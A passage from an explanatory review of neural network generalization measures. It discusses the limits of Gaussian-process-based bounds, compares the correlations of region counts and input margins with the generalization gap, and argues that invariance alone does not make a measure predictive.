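Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and use the bound as a reference point for judging other measures. They also point out that the bound applies to a random network that fits the data, which may differ from the network that training finds. Farhang and colleagues observed such differences when they compared random and trained networks on five images. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, the changes in a network's hidden layers that help it represent the data. This is partly why networks of ordinary width can do better than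 their very wide limit.

The bound and the region count therefore did well in different kinds of comparison. Li and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data with different settings, while Zhang and Louis compared datasets and changes to the data. A high correlation in one kind of comparison is little evidence that the measure would correlate well in the other.

### Why invariance is not enough

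The two kinds of input margin give the clearest evidence that invariance alone does not make a measure predictive. Rescaling the weights or multiplying the outputs changes neither margin, but on the competition networks the ordinary margin had an average τ of 0.19 and the constrained margin had 0.66. The constrained margin did better because it uses information about how images vary.

Gastpar and colleagues' argument also applies to these measures. The network in the earlier example makes the same decisions whether its test error is zero or 25%, so its input margins and region count are also the same. An invariant measure doesn't change when the predictions stay the same, but whether it predicts the gap still depends on the data and the training method.
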